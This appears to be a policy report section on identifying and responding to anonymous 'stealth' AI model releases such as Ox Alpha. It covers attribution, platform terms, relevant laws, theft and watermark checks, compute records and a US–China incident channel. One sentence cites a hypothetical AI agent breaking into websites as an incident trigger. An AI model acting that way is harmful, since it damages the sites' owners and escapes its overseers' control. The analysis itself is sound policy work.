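When someone claims a model as their own, the probability that it is alarming falls sharply, though not to zero, because the claim could be false or the claimant could be a front for the real maker. If 5% of alarming models attracted a false claim and two-thirds of harmless ones a true claim, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.075. A claim would then lower the probability from 8% to 0.7%, and repeating the measurements on the named version would lower it further.

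Delay also has risks. Netcraft points out that while Ox Alpha was unclaimed, nobody could prove or disprove that the websites using its name belonged to its developer, so users had to decide whether to trust those sites without knowing. The risks are greater if the model is stolen and the thief could move it to another server, or if an undeclared programme is already training a successor.

The cost rule extends to this choice. If a model has an 8.3% chance of being alarming, waiting two weeks would avoid a false alarm if the model is harmless and somebody claims it, which has a probability of 0.92 × 0.67, or 0.61. Waiting would do harm if the model is alarming, which has a probability of 0.083. Waiting is therefore better if a two-week delay in a real case does less harm than about seven false alarms (0.61/0.083).

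Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient now and ordering another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. The middle range narrows as the test becomes more expensive or delays treatment longer.

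A middle-range result for an anonymous model justifies postponing a decision, but not measurements. Ox Alpha's anonymous listing disappeared within about a week, after which the service could no longer be tested in its original form. An investigator who had spent that week waiting for a developer to claim the model would have had almost nothing left to examine if none did.

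## Who can act on an alert, and how

A free anonymous test may last just a week, so an alert is useful only if somebody can act on it quickly. A gateway has a contact at the supplier, a laboratory can check whether the model is a copy of its own, and a government can sometimes order companies to hand over records. None of them alone has enough information to tell every ordinary preview from an undeclared programme.

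### What each organisation can see

| Organisation | What it can see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or coding tool | The supplier's contract, contacts and server address | Who trained the model, if the supplier is a front or a licensee |
| File host | The weights, an email address and login records | The identity of a careful uploader |
| Cloud or chip company | Customers, orders and the number of chips each one uses | What a customer trained, and who bought resold chips |
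| AI laboratory | Its own unreleased models, access logs and ownership marks | Other laboratories' private work |
| Government institute | Results of confidential tests on unreleased models | Developers that have not agreed to take part |
| Intelligence service | Intercepted messages, informants and foreign records | A small, isolated project with few staff |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither has a general power to make a gateway name a supplier. Their advantage is early access to some models, as the British institute had with GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers, but most apply to a model's developer, so the office first has to know who that is.

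An intelligence service might learn the most about a secret project, but it could rarely publish its evidence. A laboratory would be a poor choice to run the alert system, because it would learn about its rivals' unreleased products. An institute that has confidential agreements with both gateways and laboratories seems better suited, since it could consider a supplier's name alongside private test results.

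### Asking the platform

The fastest way to identify an anonymous model is often to ask the company that lists it. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) says that, if a supplier asks, the company may not "disclose the name or origin" of that supplier to users. It also says that OpenRouter will forbid suppliers by contract from trying to identify individual users. Both statements imply that OpenRouter knows who its suppliers are. According to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, OpenRouter knew in 2025 that an anonymous model on its site came from OpenAI.

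Most of the well-documented cases would have suited this approach, because they appeared on OpenRouter. If an official had asked OpenRouter about Ox Alpha on its first day, the company could probably have named Z.ai three days before Xi's measurements pointed to it. The approach would have failed with miqu-1-70b, because Hugging Face had only an uploader's account, so the company to ask was Mistral.

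A supplier's name also may not reveal who developed the model. The agreement describes stealth models as "developed by, or licensed to" the supplier, so under that description a front company could supply a model licensed from an undeclared programme.

Even so, the answer could change an investigator's estimate a great deal. Of the 15 anonymous releases with a named maker, only Union Alpha came from an unfamiliar company. Suppose an alert has an 8% chance of being right, and that one in 15 harmless releases leads to an unfamiliar name, compared with 90% of alarming ones. A familiar name would then lower the probability to about 1%, and an unfamiliar one would raise it to about 55%. The 90% is a guess, but any fingerprint test on a gateway is unlikely to move the estimate as far in a day.

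It is less clear whether OpenRouter would answer. The agreement covers what OpenRouter tells users but doesn't mention government enquiries. OpenRouter's contracts with suppliers are private and may limit what it can volunteer. US authorities could seek a court order, but a foreign government would normally need American help, and getting it could easily take longer than the test. A clause in each supplier's contract letting OpenRouter confidentially name the supplier to a chosen institute would avoid most of this delay.

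The agreement also creates risks for outside investigators. It bans reverse engineering, extracting data without permission, and publishing "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of stealth models. Counting tokens is probably not reverse engineering in the usual sense, but nobody seems to have tested this in court. The agreement also forbids using the models to create malicious code, so a government institute would need permission to measure an anonymous model's hacking ability. These terms date from 14 September 2026, and those in force during the Ox Alpha test may have differed.

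### What the law requires of an anonymous preview

No major AI law bans codenames outright. The laws require developers to tell somebody about certain models, and most of the duties depend on training compute. The estimate of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Ox Alpha shows how they would apply to a typical preview:

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Did it cover Ox Alpha? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duties | General-purpose models, for which the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a guide | Keep technical documents and publish a summary of the training data | Probably |
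| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Notify the Commission within two weeks, assess risks and report serious incidents | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report by the time of deployment | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP from the largest developers | Register with the state and report safety incidents | No |
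| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the authorities | Unclear |

#### The European Union

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data counts toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, along with pre-training. If Z.ai used another 7 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, it would still have needed to generate about 76 trillion synthetic tokens with a 40-billion-parameter model to reach the threshold. That is more than twice Ox Alpha's training corpus, so Z.ai probably didn't have to notify the Commission.

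For a larger model, the two weeks begin when the developer reaches the threshold or learns that it will. The Commission could therefore know about a model long before it appears on a gateway, although the notice might not include its codename.

The Act exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A week of free use by thousands of programmers looks much more like a market release than laboratory research. If it counts as one, a developer outside the EU would normally need an authorised representative there. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this requirement and from some of the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Z.ai published Ox Alpha's weights only after the anonymous test, so it may not have qualified for the exemption during the test.

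Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. Z.ai fits this definition better than OpenRouter, which only relayed requests. However, the definition depends on a release carrying somebody's name. No known court decision settles whether a codename is enough, or whether a gateway that lists itself as the author, as OpenRouter did with Owl Alpha, takes on a provider's duties. OpenRouter's *terms of service enterprise* describe the models as belonging to third parties, but a private contract can't determine who has a legal duty.

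The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 90 requires the alert to include the provider's point of contact, which outsiders did not have for Ox Alpha. No one has tested whether the gateway's contact details would do instead.

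#### California, New York and China

SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained the model, so a gateway that only relays it is not the responsible developer. The transparency report must include the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, so publishing it would largely end the developer's anonymity. But the law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company could argue that a stealth preview falls under this exclusion. That argument is also untested, and it is weaker if programmers are using the model for their daily work.

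New York's RAISE Act requires registration from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration should give the state a list of the largest developers, but the state can't tell from that list which one is behind a codename. Ox Alpha's estimated compute was about one-thirtieth of the threshold in both states.

China's rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and a company that offers a model through an API counts as a provider under them. Ox Alpha ran on an American gateway, which suggests that the filing duty did not apply. This would be less certain if Z.ai had also intended the test for users in China. In any case, foreign investigators would learn little about an unnamed model from a filing for an earlier GLM model.

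These laws mostly help rule out ordinary companies. An undeclared programme would probably not register, and the EU Act does not cover AI systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

### Whether platforms should allow anonymous releases

Supporters of anonymous testing argue that a famous name influences users' judgement. Politis makes this argument for Ox Alpha. It matters most for competition, because anonymity lets users judge a little-known company such as Unbiased alongside OpenAI on the quality of its work. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that Ox Alpha more than doubled DeepSeek's usage on OpenRouter while nobody knew who had made it. But Ox Alpha was free with nearly unlimited use, so its popularity doesn't reflect quality alone. Blind comparison sites offer a fairer test, and visitors don't usually have to send a company's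 private code to use them.

The strongest objection concerns users' data. There were three accounts of how the provider handled it during the Ox Alpha test. OpenRouter said in its listing that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews also allowed training, evaluation and improvement, while OpenCode advertised that the provider kept nothing. The two services' promises could both have been true if Z.ai treated requests from each service differently. Users who wanted their data deleted didn't know whom to ask.

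OpenRouter's September agreement partly resolves the conflict by making training depend on what each listing discloses. It also requires users to promise that they have every permission needed to send their data. A European company would find that promise hard to keep for personal data, because EU law generally requires a contract with any outside firm that processes such data on its behalf.

Keeping customer data isn't unusual among named developers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026, Anthropic required business customers of its most advanced models to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping their data. Unlike users of an unattributed model, those customers could compare the two policies and knew which company to hold responsible.

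Anonymity can also hide legal and political facts that a user would want to know. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. Those controls can cover software and technical data, so a programmer who sent controlled code to Ox Alpha might have broken the rules without knowing who was receiving it. Before Z.ai came forward, the research firm CTGT found that Ox Alpha answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as American models do, but was as heavily censored as DeepSeek V4 Flash on Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of China's government. Most users would have had no particular reason to look for this finding.

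These objections support requiring an accountable provider more than banning codenames. A gateway could verify who developed the model, publish the country where the data goes and a single set of retention terms, and give the developer's name to an authority on request. The developer could still run a blind test. This would not cover models released by torrent, and a front company might pass a careless check, but it would cover the channels where most known anonymous models have appeared.

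### A graded response

An investigator should begin with steps that do little damage if the suspicion is wrong. As the cost rule implies, a step that could harm a company or relations between countries needs stronger evidence than one that would waste only a few hours.

| Step | Evidence that should trigger it | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Any unattributed release | A few hours of work |
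| Repeat the capability test | A score near or above the public record | Several days of work, and a misleading headline if early results leak |
| Ask the platform | A strong result on new tasks | A leak of a company's launch plans, and less trust in the platform |
| Check with laboratories for theft | A match to a laboratory's models without its involvement, or a lead too large for the named supplier | Rumours of a theft, and information about a rival's product |
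| Examine compute records | A supplier whose known chips could not have trained the model, and no sign of copying | Intrusion into innocent customers' business |
| Contact another government | Specific evidence of a state's involvement, such as a customer record or an informant | A diplomatic dispute, retaliation or exposed intelligence sources |

#### Preserving and testing

OpenRouter can remove a stealth model without notice, so an investigator should immediately save the listing, the terms, the raw answers, the token counts and any error messages, with the time of each. The hash that Xi advises publishing should cover these files too, because others could dispute logs dated only by the investigator's own clock. If OpenRouter removes the model, other people can still apply new methods to the saved answers.

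The capability test comes before any enquiry because early scores can mislead, as they did with Ox Alpha. Within three days of his ten-task test, Ben Davis ran the full DeepSWE set and found the model roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, SiliconANGLE reported. A government that had acted on the ten-task score would have investigated a capability lead that did not exist.

Leaks at this stage could also move share prices. Z.ai has been publicly listed since January 2026, and The Next Web noted that its first detailed earnings report was due five days after it claimed Ox Alpha as its own. If officials had leaked a mistaken finding that a Chinese model was far ahead of every American one, investors might have traded on it.

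#### Checking for theft

An investigator who suspects theft should ask several laboratories the same neutral question, so that the enquiry doesn't single one out. Each laboratory can compare the anonymous model with its own private versions. Some may also have put hidden ownership marks in their models. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes training a model so that the meanings of its answers in a chosen field follow private templates. The owner later asks a suspect model ordinary questions and looks for those patterns across many answers. A thief who saw the questions would have trouble recognising the test. However, a thief might obtain the templates or deliberately train the mark away, and the method can't help with a model that had no mark when it was stolen.

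A positive match is not enough for a public accusation. *Stemma*'s developers warn that its scores are statistical evidence and that a false match could cause legal or reputational harm, and they advise against using the scores as the only basis for enforcement. Development records and access logs would be better evidence, but a laboratory may be reluctant to share them or admit a breach. California's law requires a report of stolen frontier weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so officials may not know that a theft has occurred.

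#### Compute records

Investigators should ask cloud companies which customers used a particular number of chips in a particular period, instead of requesting every customer's history. For example, if a model seems to have needed 10,000 H100s for three months, small accounts are irrelevant unless there are signs that somebody split the work among them.

A new American export rule may improve these records. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that from 19 November 2026, shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences. The applications should show officials where the chips are going and who will receive them. But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so a developer that rented chips from an American cloud company in Malaysia might not appear in the licence records.

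### The US–China incident channel

The most obvious route for an enquiry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is a channel they announced in September 2026. The White House described it as a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. China's version uses "AI incidents" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Neither government's statement defines an incident.

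Officials and experts have mostly described the US-China channel as a way for each country to warn the other about an emergency. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

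An anonymous model with a very high score doesn't fit these descriptions unless it has caused harm. A stolen model that was attacking hospitals probably would, and the American government could then describe the attack and ask for help to stop it without first proving who trained the model. If it asked China about a model that had only scored surprisingly well, it would be asking China to disclose what its companies or government can do, and would reveal what the United States can and cannot detect.

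Even a suitable enquiry would depend on arrangements that neither the US nor the Chinese government has made public. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for alerting each other and probably dedicated technical staff. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later.

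Chinese officials might also be unable to answer quickly. A Chinese company may test a model abroad without telling the central government, so officials would have to find the right company before confirming or denying anything. If US officials had asked about Ox Alpha through such a channel, the reply could easily have taken longer than the six days Z.ai took to claim the model.
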